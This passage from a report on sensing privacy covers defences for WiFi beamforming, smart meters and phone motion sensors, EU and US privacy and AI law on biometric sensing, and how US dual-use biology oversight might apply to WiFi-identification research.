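For beamforming, x could be the channel with one person in the room, x′ the channel with a different person there instead, and y the report the client sends. If ε is 0, the report is equally likely in both cases and reveals nothing about which person is there. If ε is 1, it is at most about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. A smaller ε needs more randomness in the reported angles, which makes the beam less accurate.

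Unlike adding noise and testing it against today's attacks, this approach sets a limit that holds against any method of analysis invented later, which matters for equipment that stays in use for a decade. But the 2025 proposal has been tested only in simulation, which cannot show how real routers would perform with the altered reports.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of reports grows, because the limits generally add up. Each walk in Karlsruhe produced about 40 reports. With an ε of 1 each, they would guarantee only a total ε of 40, which allows a ratio of e⁴⁰ and is no practical protection. To keep the total at 1 for a single walk, each report would need an ε of 0.025, and someone who stays at home all evening affects many thousands of reports. These totals are worst cases. The actual leak could be much smaller, but a good guarantee for each report doesn't ensure that.

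### Batteries and shared totals for electricity meters

An electricity meter records the power a home draws from the grid, so a battery can hide appliances by supplying part of their power. In the earlier kettle example, the battery would have to supply 2,000 watts for three minutes, or 100 watt-hours. It could then recharge slowly, but recharging at a steady 100 watts would produce a step in the meter readings the same size as the refrigerator's. The battery's controller therefore also has to vary how it runs the battery.

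A larger battery can hide the daily routine. A home that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day draws 417 watts on average, but might draw only 150 watts during the eight hours when everyone is asleep. To keep the meter at 417 watts all night, the battery would have to absorb about 2.1 kilowatt-hours, which it could release during the day. Many home batteries hold several times that much.

A long absence is harder to hide. If the same home uses 150 watts around the clock while the family is on holiday, the battery must absorb 6.4 kilowatt-hours a day to keep the meter reading at its usual level. A 10 kilowatt-hour battery would be full after about a day and a half, and the meter would then show the drop. The household also loses some energy each time the battery charges and discharges, and can't make full use of the battery to store cheap electricity. If the manufacturer collects the battery's data,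 it learns the household's routine instead.

Grid operators often need only the total electricity use for a street. Meters can provide this total without revealing individual readings if each adds a random number to its reading and the random numbers add up to zero.

| Home | Actual reading | Random number | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 W | +410 | 710 |
| B | 700 W | −950 | −250 |
| C | 200 W | +540 | 740 |
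| Total | 1,200 W | 0 | 1,200 |

In practice, the meters draw the numbers from a very large range and change them for every reading, so a single transmitted value reveals nothing useful. For billing, each meter can separately add up its own charges for the month.

If one meter fails to report, the random numbers no longer cancel and the total is useless until the other meters correct for it. The group also has to be large and fairly stable. An operator that gets the total for 20 homes, and then for 19 of them, can subtract to find the missing home's reading.

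Adding up a home's electricity readings over time, for example into daily totals, needs no new equipment. In Jawurek and colleagues' tests, daily totals were far harder to match to a home than hourly readings. Daily totals are enough to calculate many bills, but when prices change by the hour, they are enough only if the meter calculates the charge itself. They offer no protection from someone who already knows a few of the totals.

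### Sampling limits and permissions for motion sensors

Phone makers can restrict motion sensors through the operating system, which is quicker than changing WiFi. Apps written for Android 12 (released in 2021) or later normally get at most 200 readings a second. An app can exceed the limit by declaring a special permission, which Android grants at installation without asking the user. The limit applies even to these apps if the user switches off the microphone for the whole phone.

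A limit of 200 readings a second makes speech harder to recover, but some speech remains in the data because of the aliasing described earlier. Filtering out frequencies above 100 hertz before sampling would work better than only taking fewer readings.

The limit on how often apps can read motion sensors does almost nothing to prevent them from recognizing people by their gait. People take about two steps a second, so even twenty readings a second would capture most of the rhythm of their walk. A limit low enough to hide a person's gait would break many games and fitness apps.

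Permissions could limit sensor access to the apps that need it, but Android applies them unevenly. Since Android 10, an app must ask the user before reading the phone's step counter, but it can read the raw accelerometer data without asking and count steps from that. Requiring permission for the raw data instead would protect people better, because a step total leaves out nearly all the detail that identifies a person by their walk.

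Apple dealt with the calibration fingerprint described earlier by adding random noise to the sensor's output before applying the phone's corrections, so the difference between two readings is no longer an exact multiple of the correction factor. The noise is smaller than one step of the sensor's scale, so it makes little difference to ordinary apps.

### Reporting a flaw that belongs to a standard

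The calibration flaw also shows how coordinated vulnerability disclosure works when one company controls the product. Under this practice, a researcher reports a security flaw privately to the company responsible, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes the details. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the company can't delay indefinitely. The secrecy protects users because attackers don't learn of the flaw until a fix is available or nearly ready.

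Zhang, Beresford and Sheret reported the flaw to Apple in August 2018. Apple fixed it in a March 2019 update, and the researchers published their findings in May.

A flaw in a standard can affect thousands of products, but disclosure may still work if each manufacturer can repair its own. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef found a flaw, known as KRACK, in the key exchange that the WiFi standard defined. It let attackers make devices reuse encryption keys. Vanhoef and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organise such disclosures, warned manufacturers before publication. Manufacturers could fix the flaw in software, and a repaired phone could still connect to an unrepaired router.

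If a client device started encrypting its beamforming reports on its own, existing access points couldn't read them. The two devices need a common format, and some chips may be too slow to use it. There is also no faulty product to recall, because the standard requires devices to broadcast readable reports.

The usual disclosure deadline doesn't suit this kind of problem either. Nearly four years passed between the November 2022 document on protected reports and the publication of 802.11bi, and older devices will stay in use for years after that. Keeping an attack secret for that long would leave users unaware of it, even though anyone could discover it from the published report format. Publishing early at least lets router owners turn off beamforming and gives the working group a reason to act, although attackers also learn what is possible.

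Researchers can still notify chip makers and the working group before publishing. IEEE accepts suggestions for revising its standards from anyone, member or not, and asks for specific changes to the text. The comment on protecting 802.11bf's sensing packets named a possible mechanism but included no proposed wording. A comment that defined and measured the harm and proposed replacement text would at least have addressed the objections Zhang and colleagues gave for rejecting the original.

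## Privacy, search and AI law

A standards group can change what future WiFi devices broadcast, but the law determines what people may do with the signals that existing devices emit. A law can restrict the device (who may install a sensor or point it at somebody), the data (what anyone may record and keep), the inference (what anyone may work out from the data) or the use (what anyone may do with the inference). A law that covers only particular devices or listed kinds of data can miss latent capabilities, because a better model can create a new risk without any change to the device or the kind of data.

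### Personal and biometric data in the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies mainly to data, whatever device recorded it. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under recital 26 of the regulation's preamble, people are identifiable, even without a name, if the holder of the data or anyone else is reasonably likely to have the means to single them out, given the cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website's record of a visitor's changing internet address can be personal data if the site has a legal way to get the visitor's identity from their internet provider.

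Biometric data is personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. The definition mentions facial images and fingerprints only as examples, so a gait signature calculated from WiFi signals can qualify. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A raw channel measurement can therefore be ordinary personal data, or not personal data at all, until somebody turns it into a signature for recognising people.

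Article 9 also protects information about health, religion and sexual orientation, and this protection covers some inferences. In *OT* (2022), a case about a Lithuanian public official's declaration of interests, the Court of Justice held that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because it indirectly reveals sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a wrist recording becomes health data when someone uses a model like Sensori to predict Parkinson's disease from it, if not earlier. If the possibility of such a prediction were enough, most recordings of human movement would already be health data.

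The GDPR comes closest to regulating latent capabilities in its rule on purpose. Article 5 requires anyone who collects personal data to specify a purpose, and forbids later processing that is incompatible with it. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection and the consequences for the people concerned. An employer that recorded channel data to find weak spots in the office WiFi could not normally turn it into an attendance log just because a new model made that possible. But the rule applies only to personal data, and it treats later scientific research as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards.

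Purely personal or household activities fall outside the GDPR. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a home security camera that also filmed the public footpath did not qualify for this exemption. A home motion detector that picks up the neighbours might fail to qualify for the same reason.

### AI Act duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depends more on an AI system's purpose. It defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The preamble lists gait, posture and heart rate among the features such systems may recognise, so a system that uses WiFi or radar can meet the definition.

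Article 5 bans the police from using these systems in real time in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it. The ban does not cover private businesses or searches of old recordings, but the act classes systems used in these ways as high-risk and requires that they be tested and documented and that people stay in charge of decisions.

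Most of those duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the act, the most important for sensing moved the high-risk duties for biometric and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties were delayed because the technical standards and testing bodies they depend on were not ready. The delay also covers law enforcement systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

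| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
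| Bans on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including those for remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |

The amendment kept the existing bans but weakened the duty to train staff in the use of AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

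To reduce false matches, one of the delayed duties requires two competent people to each confirm a remote biometric system's identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. Reviewers can check a face match by comparing two photographs, but they can't check a WiFi match by looking at two recordings, so a second reviewer may add little unless they also have video.

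Makers of high-risk systems will also have to state how accurate those systems are. The act leaves the details of testing largely to technical standards, and an accuracy figure for a WiFi sensing system would mean little if all the test recordings came from one visit.

### A café that logs beamforming reports

Suppose a café owner in the EU records beamforming reports on a spare laptop and never asks for anyone's name. The owner's legal position depends on what data they keep and what they do with it.

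| What the owner does | GDPR | AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts customers, deletes the reports at once and keeps hourly totals | Covers any personal data in the reports until deletion, but normally not the totals | No specific duty |
| Keeps the reports with the hardware addresses of customers' phones | Personal data in most cases | No specific duty |
| Estimates customers' sex from their movements | Personal data if a customer is identifiable | Must inform customers |
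| Builds signatures to recognise returning customers | Biometric data, normally requiring explicit consent | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |

A phone often uses the same MAC address each time it joins a particular network, even if that address is random, so the address links a customer's visits.

The difficult case is when the owner deletes the phone addresses and keeps only the reports from the café's own television. These reports still record how people moved through the room. But the owner could argue that they identify nobody, because the WiFi systems in *MultiGait* could not recognise people months later, even when they walked alone.

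However, the owner may also have security footage or card payment times that could show who walked to the counter at 9:14. This could be enough to make the matching part of the log personal data, even if WiFi identification does not improve. Under Recital 26, technological developments also count, so a better recognition method could make the whole log personal data. A careful owner would either treat it as personal data from the start or not keep it.

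Until December 2027, the AI Act requires the owner to inform customers about a system that guesses their sex, but not about one that recognises them when they return. The GDPR fills most of this gap, since it requires the owner to inform customers and normally to get their explicit consent. A notice on the door would meet only the first requirement.

### Kyllo and technology in general public use

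In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private parties such as a café owner. Police normally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search of a home.

The leading case on sensing from outside a home is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In January 1992, federal agents pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon from a car across the street. The roof over the garage and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. A judge issued a warrant based partly on the scan, and agents found more than 100 plants.

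The court held by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search. The rule in Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could not have learned without entering. The details need not be intimate or precise. The rule suits WiFi sensing well because an attack such as LeakyBeam reveals from outside whether anyone is in, which police might otherwise have to enter to find out.

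The public-use condition is the weak point. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called it "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the imager was outside general public use, because its maker had produced almost 1,000 units, competing and earlier models numbered in the thousands, and anyone could rent one from about half a dozen companies. The majority did not say how widely a device must be used to count as being in general public use.

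Whether WiFi sensing is in general public use depends on whether the relevant technology is the hardware or the software. LeakyBeam ran on an ordinary laptop, and laptops with WiFi cards are plainly in general public use. Software that detects people through walls is still uncommon, although Comcast's motion alerts are making a related kind of sensing familiar.

A precedent that the majority in *Kyllo* relied on favours the broader reading. The court had earlier allowed police to look into a back garden from an aircraft because flying had become routine, even though most people fly to travel rather than to look into gardens. But the majority wrote that its rule applies "at least where" the technology is not in general use, so a later court could also protect homes from common technology.

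*Kyllo* also distinguishes measurement from inference. The majority rejected the idea that police escape the rule if they have to interpret a heat image, but agreed in a footnote that an inference alone is not a search. So if police lawfully hold a year of electricity readings and later use a new model to learn more from them, *Kyllo* gives no clear reason to treat the second analysis as a new search.

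A more recent case, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns records that companies hold. Police investigating a robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's phone location data from Google. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a search, and left the lower court to decide whether the warrant made it reasonable. The government had argued that users gave up their privacy by choosing to share their location, and that most users chose not to share it. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority refused to let constitutional protection depend on how many people opt in, partly because no percentage would be a sensible cut-off.

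The same objection applies to counting how many people own a sensing device, though *Chatrie* concerned phone records, not a scan of a home. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that technological change should not reduce what people "had reasonably thought they could withhold" from officials. If courts applied that principle to WiFi, the spread of sensing would matter less than it does under *Kyllo*.

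### Smart meters in Naperville

Naperville, a city in Illinois, owns its electricity utility. It used an $11 million federal grant to replace residents' meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. It stored the readings for up to three years, or about 105,000 readings per home. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but that meter recorded the same data. A group of residents sued the city.

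In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that collecting these readings was a search. It found the meters' data at least as revealing as that from the thermal imager in *Kyllo*, and said smart meters were "not yet so pervasive" as to be in general public use. The court rejected the city's argument that residents had voluntarily shared the data by buying electricity, because people don't accept near-constant monitoring just by having electricity at home.

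The residents nevertheless lost, because the court found the search reasonable without a warrant. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. Frequent readings also helped the utility restore power after failures and charge less when demand was low. The judges warned that their conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

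The case ended before trial, so the court had to accept the residents' plausible claims as true. One was that 15-minute data shows when people eat and which appliances they use. The experiments described earlier support this only in part, since 15-minute averages hide the use of a kettle or toaster but often still show when a home is empty. Showing that a home is empty may be enough to make collecting the data a search, because under *Kyllo* every detail inside a home counts as intimate.

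The public-use reasoning is now less convincing. Most American electricity customers now have smart meters, and a court that only counted meters could decide differently today. The better reading is that ordinary people do not use meters to observe other people's homes, no matter how many meters utilities install.

### The Sacramento litigation

Police access, which the Naperville judges had treated as a limited risk, was the central issue in Sacramento, California. For more than a decade, the city's police asked the public utility for lists of heavy electricity users in entire postal districts, hoping to find people growing cannabis. Two residents and a community group, the Asian American Liberation Network, sued in September 2022. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that helped represent them, says the utility searched the records of all 650,000 customers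 several times a year and sent police more than 33,000 tips. EFF says the utility also looked for suspicious patterns in hourly readings.

California law requires utilities to keep customers' electricity data confidential, with an exception for ongoing investigations. The utility made this exception easy to invoke by giving police a request form with the claim of an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. In November 2025, the court ruled that regular requests for data on whole districts, with no evidence of a particular crime, were not an investigation.

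The latest ruling on the merits is the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January. It applies only to the utility, which must stop giving police customer information by postal district unless there is an ongoing investigation. The residents lost their claims against the city and their claim that the programme violated the California constitution, and the community group lacked standing to sue.

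The judgment therefore restricts only disclosure, so the utility can still record hourly consumption and look for patterns in it. EFF argues that the court's constitutional ruling overlooked this problem, because the utility analysed detailed data at the request of police and passed on what it found. The court did not rule on a Fourth Amendment claim.

Enforcing an existing confidentiality rule took four years of litigation, with almost 100,000 pages of documents and seven depositions, according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). The lawyers had to subpoena other local governments because the utility had not kept much of its correspondence with police. They asked for about $2.1 million, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 April 2026.

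### State biometric laws

State biometric laws cover private companies, which the Fourth Amendment does not. The best known is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting a person's biometric identifier, a company must explain why it is collecting the identifier and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

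The Illinois act defines a biometric identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The list does not include gait or the pattern a body leaves in a radio signal. The act also covers "biometric information" in any form, but only if it derives from an identifier on the list. An Illinois café could therefore probably recognise customers by their walk without breaching the act. The act is more likely to cover a system like the one Braga and colleagues tested, which recognises a hand held over a WiFi antenna, because a court might regard this as a scan of hand geometry.

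Other states use broader definitions.

| State law | Characteristics covered | Covers gait? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Closed list | No | Affected people |
| Texas, Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act | Almost the same closed list | No | Attorney general |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Physiological, biological and behavioural | Yes, by name | State authorities |
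| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Physiological, biological and behavioural | Yes, by name | Affected people and attorney general |
| Colorado, 2024 amendment to its Privacy Act | Biological, physical and behavioural | Yes, as a behavioural pattern | Attorney general and district attorneys |

These laws can cover WiFi sensing without mentioning it. California and Washington count gait patterns that contain identifying information as biometric data, whatever sensor records them. California's act does not cover small businesses, because it applies only above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $25 million. Washington's act has no such minimum, so a café in Seattle that recognised customers by their walk would probably need their consent.

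Colorado comes closest to regulating a capability before anyone uses it. Its definition of a biometric identifier includes data generated by analysing someone's characteristics if the data "can be processed" to identify them, even if the company has not used it that way. California's definition requires that the data be used, or intended to be used, to establish identity. Colorado's wording might cover the café's stored movement data before anyone built a recognition system. But, as under the GDPR, whether the data can identify someone depends on the best available method, and no reliable method is known for WiFi recordings from different days.

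### Regulating use or restricting collection

These gaps have led some people to argue that the law should concentrate on how data is used. Craig Mundie, then a senior adviser at Microsoft, argued in *Privacy Pragmatism* (2014) that asking for consent when data is collected no longer works, because much collection is passive and nobody can foresee what later analysis will reveal. He proposed encrypting personal data together with rules about permitted uses, which software would have to obey. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, of which Mundie was a member, also recommended in 2014 that policy focus more on use and less on collection and analysis.

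In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that special rules for sensitive data cannot work, because ordinary data can reveal almost anything sensitive. He wants the law to respond instead to the harm and risk of using data. Sensing research supports his premise, since the same recording from a wrist sensor can be used to count someone's steps or help predict a disease.

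WiFi is another reason to regulate how data is used rather than whether it is collected. A router must measure the channel to receive messages, so a ban on collecting that measurement would disable the network. A rule on use could let an access point aim its signal and a care home detect falls, while forbidding an insurer to infer illness.

The law professor Chris Hoofnagle replied to Mundie in *The Potemkinism of Privacy Pragmatism* (2014). He argued that regulating only how data is used amounts to deregulation, since companies could collect whatever they liked and the public would be left to discover any misuse. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger went further in a 2018 essay, calling for a complete ban on facial recognition because they believed rules on its use would not prevent its spread or abuse.

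The Sacramento case supports Hoofnagle's argument. The programme ran for years despite a confidentiality law, and stopping it took a long lawsuit against an organisation that had kept few records of it. Misuse by a private company would probably be harder to find, because outsiders cannot request its documents under public records laws.

Keeping data out of companies' hands has worked more reliably. Google now stores location histories on users' phones, and NC Criminal Law notes that a warrant served on the company will not produce them. Dutch grid operators likewise cannot disclose 15-minute meter readings they never collected.

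For home WiFi, this suggests a rule limiting when companies can keep or transfer measurements. A chip could measure the channel, use the result and discard it within a fraction of a second, but a company would need a specific, agreed purpose to keep the measurements or send them elsewhere. Defenders of use regulation can fairly object that this rule would deprive researchers of recordings that might later prove valuable, as the old wrist recordings behind Sensori did. Researchers can still get such data from people who agree to take part in studies, but it costs more to collect and is less varied.

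Neither approach does much about a stranger with a laptop, because residents are unlikely to notice that their data is being collected or find out that it is being used. A law can punish the stranger only if other evidence turns up.

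## Biological dual-use oversight applied to sensing research

Most privacy law applies once somebody has a recording or wants to use one, but US rules on dangerous biology apply earlier, when a scientist seeks funding for an experiment. These rules deal with *dual-use research*, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, making a flu virus spread between mammals can show which mutations to watch for in nature, but it can also show how to start a pandemic. *BFId* likewise warned that WiFi could be used to identify people and described how to do it.

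### From two lists to a test of risk

The US rules grew out of a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers then voluntarily paused work on the virus until early 2013 while the community considered the risks.

In 2012, the government introduced a policy that listed 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A project needed special review only if it used a listed agent in a listed kind of experiment. The 2012 policy made federal funding agencies responsible for finding such projects, and a 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. If a project raised concern, the institution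 had to agree with the funder on a plan to reduce the risk, and the funder could withhold money from an institution that didn't comply.

Research on viruses that might cause a pandemic had separate rules. *High Risk Research* (2026), from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a funding pause that began in 2014. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Guidance issued in 2017 recommended that departments review such projects before funding them.

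A May 2024 policy combined the two sets of rules and covered more experiments, though fewer than the government had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy took effect in May 2025, a day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new rules had passed and none had appeared.

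The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents and applies to any microorganism or infectious material that can cause harm. It keeps a list of seven outcomes, which are very similar to the experiments listed in 2012. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences".

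In early December 2026, the new system was not yet fully working. Agencies had until 18 October to set up a federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, but apparently no one had announced that either task was complete. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the affected projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements, so the pause that began in 2025 was probably still in force. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees.

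### How a proposal moves through the 2026 policy

Once the system is running, a proposal for federal money will go through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could produce one of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society, and confirms the answer in writing. A remote possibility doesn't count. Experts in the field would have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".
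2. If the answer may be yes, the researcher and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a risk-mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it doesn't become the prohibited kind. It must also set out safeguards, such as better computer security, restricted access to the laboratory or advance notice to journals.
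4. The federal review body examines the project and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. A researcher whose work may have become the prohibited kind must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.
6. If a researcher or institution breaks the rules, the agency can withdraw its money and bar them from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

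The system depends heavily on the researcher's own answer in step 1. As a check, funding agencies must look for projects that researchers failed to flag, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report risky projects that others pay for, but the policy's funding ban doesn't cover those projects. Purely computational work normally remains eligible for funding, even if it designs new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

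### How well the rules have worked

It is hard to tell whether these rules have prevented any accidents or attacks. GAO's literature review found no outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research, although some sources considered it a possible origin of COVID-19. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought the evidence proved that origin beyond reasonable doubt. The lack of confirmed accidents could mean that the rules work, that such accidents are rare anyway or that investigators can't trace them.

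The experts also disagreed about the benefits. Seven of the eight said the research had improved scientific knowledge, but the group split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Reviewers therefore have to weigh risks and benefits that are both uncertain.

There is better evidence about how the reviews work. GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) found that the health department's policy did not make clear how the department reviewed proposals, and that gaps might let some research escape oversight. GAO recommended standard terms and more public information about the reviewers and their criteria, but the department had not carried out these recommendations by December 2025. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group US Right to Know, reports that hardly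 anyone outside the process knew who sat on the review committee.

In its 2026 report, GAO was more positive about the reviews themselves, finding the department's procedures consistent with federal guidance on assessing laboratory risks. But it also found that the department still did not always tell the public what risks its reviewers had found or how researchers had reduced them.

A list of dangerous agents is fairly easy to apply but can quickly go out of date. Updating it can also do harm. According to MeriTalk, health officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged pathogen to the government's list of regulated agents would burden clinics and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork during an emergency.

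Replacing the list with a general test of risk makes the rules harder to interpret. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the 2024 policy's replacement could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive.

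The 2025 suspension shows how broad wording can affect research. Agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the new policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the new policy will also stop useful work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, one of the society's officers argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead.

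### Running BFId through the system

The US policy could not have applied to *BFId*, because the project had German funding and used no biological agent. But suppose a public funder had copied the policy for sensing research, and the Karlsruhe team had applied to that funder for money in 2024.

If the funder had used a list of hazardous signals, the list would probably have included channel state information (CSI), because researchers had been identifying people from it for years. It might have left out beamforming feedback information (BFI), because nobody had yet used that to identify anyone. Listing every WiFi measurement would have covered BFI but also sent a lot of harmless network engineering to the reviewers. Even a list containing only BFI would have covered all 15 earlier BFI systems that Todt and colleagues compare, including one that measures the size of objects.

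A trigger based on capability would have worked better. It could cover projects likely to produce a method that identifies people without their cooperation, using equipment already in wide use, and that works on more people or needs less specialised equipment than published methods. *BFId* would clearly have met this definition, because the team's main hypothesis was that BFI could reveal identity, and they planned to test this on a large group with ordinary WiFi hardware.

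The second part of the US test, serious harm to society, is harder to apply. The policy defines this harm as the result of an "event", for example a disease outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Todt and colleagues worried about more gradual harm, such as a government using a café's WiFi to recognise protesters who later walk past. How serious this is depends on whether the method still works on another day, which nobody knew in 2024. *MultiGait* later provided evidence that it mostly fails.

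Relying on researchers to flag their own projects would also have singled out the wrong teams. Todt and colleagues described their system as an attack, so they would presumably have reported the risk. But the many teams that called similar systems "privacy-preserving" might honestly have answered that their work raised no concern. Auditors could catch some of these cases, but only if they understood sensing.

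Suitable reviewers would have been hard to find. A university committee would need people who understand radio signals, machine learning and surveillance, and at many universities the few who do would be the applicants' colleagues. The university's ethics commission approved the *BFId* recordings, but such commissions mainly protect a study's participants.

A national review body could bring in outside experts, but copying the US model would risk alerting intelligence agencies to new surveillance methods before the public knew of them. The US body must include experts in law enforcement and national security, and intelligence agencies must have a chance to contribute. These agencies can help biology reviewers judge whether terrorists might use a result, but they are also potential customers for sensing research.

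A mitigation plan of the kind used in biology would have contained little. The only change certain to prevent the dangerous result was to skip testing whether BFI identifies people, which was the purpose of the study. Recording only ten people would have made the result less alarming but also less informative. Keeping the software secret would have achieved little, since it was a standard neural network. The team already planned to share its recordings only on request.

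Reviewers could still have improved the project by requiring the team to invite some participants back on another day before publishing, to see whether the 99.5% figure held. They could also have made the team notify the WiFi standards group and set aside money to test a defence. Todt and colleagues called for research on defences, but the only one they tested was making reports less frequent.

The funder could have refused to pay for the research, but this might not have stopped it. The team used ordinary WiFi equipment and paid each of the 197 participants €15, or less than €3,000 in total. Salaries and laboratory space cost much more, but a company or university department that already had both could have done the experiment without a grant.

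### How biology and sensing differ

The biological rules depend on features of the research that sensing mostly lacks.

| Feature | Dangerous biology | Sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of hazards | Possible for known pathogens, but quickly out of date | Impractical, because so many devices can sense people |
| Scarce materials | Regulated pathogens and DNA made to order | Few, apart from large labelled datasets |
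| Containment | Secure laboratories can hold a pathogen | The equipment is already in homes and public places |
| Public funding | Important, but private work is a known gap | Important for universities, but companies do much of the development |
| How harm happens | One release could start a pandemic | Mostly builds up over many recordings |
| Effect of publication | May help monitor diseases, but also help attackers | Helps users and standards groups respond, but also helps attackers |

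Governments can control biology without relying on grants because some of its materials are scarce. Laboratories need federal permission to hold certain pathogens, and companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is buying. But according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government's screening rules cover only federally funded scientists. WiFi sensing has no comparable material to screen, because anyone can buy a suitable laptop.

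Containment is also much less useful in sensing research than in biology. A secure laboratory can keep a dangerous virus away from the public, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's laboratory safety rules to all biohazards. A stolen copy of the trained *BFId* model would have recognised only the study's participants, and only with the WiFi devices in the right positions. For everyone else, the important finding was that their own devices might reveal who they are.

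Every laboratory that makes a dangerous virus adds its own risk of an accident, so a funder that refuses one project reduces the danger even if another laboratory does the same experiment. A second team that learns to identify people from WiFi signals adds much less risk, because the first team's paper has already shown how. Refusing to fund the first team mainly delays the discovery until someone else makes it. During the delay, fewer people can misuse the method, but fewer people know that they need a defence, so refusal is worthwhile only if the delay prevents more harm than it causes.

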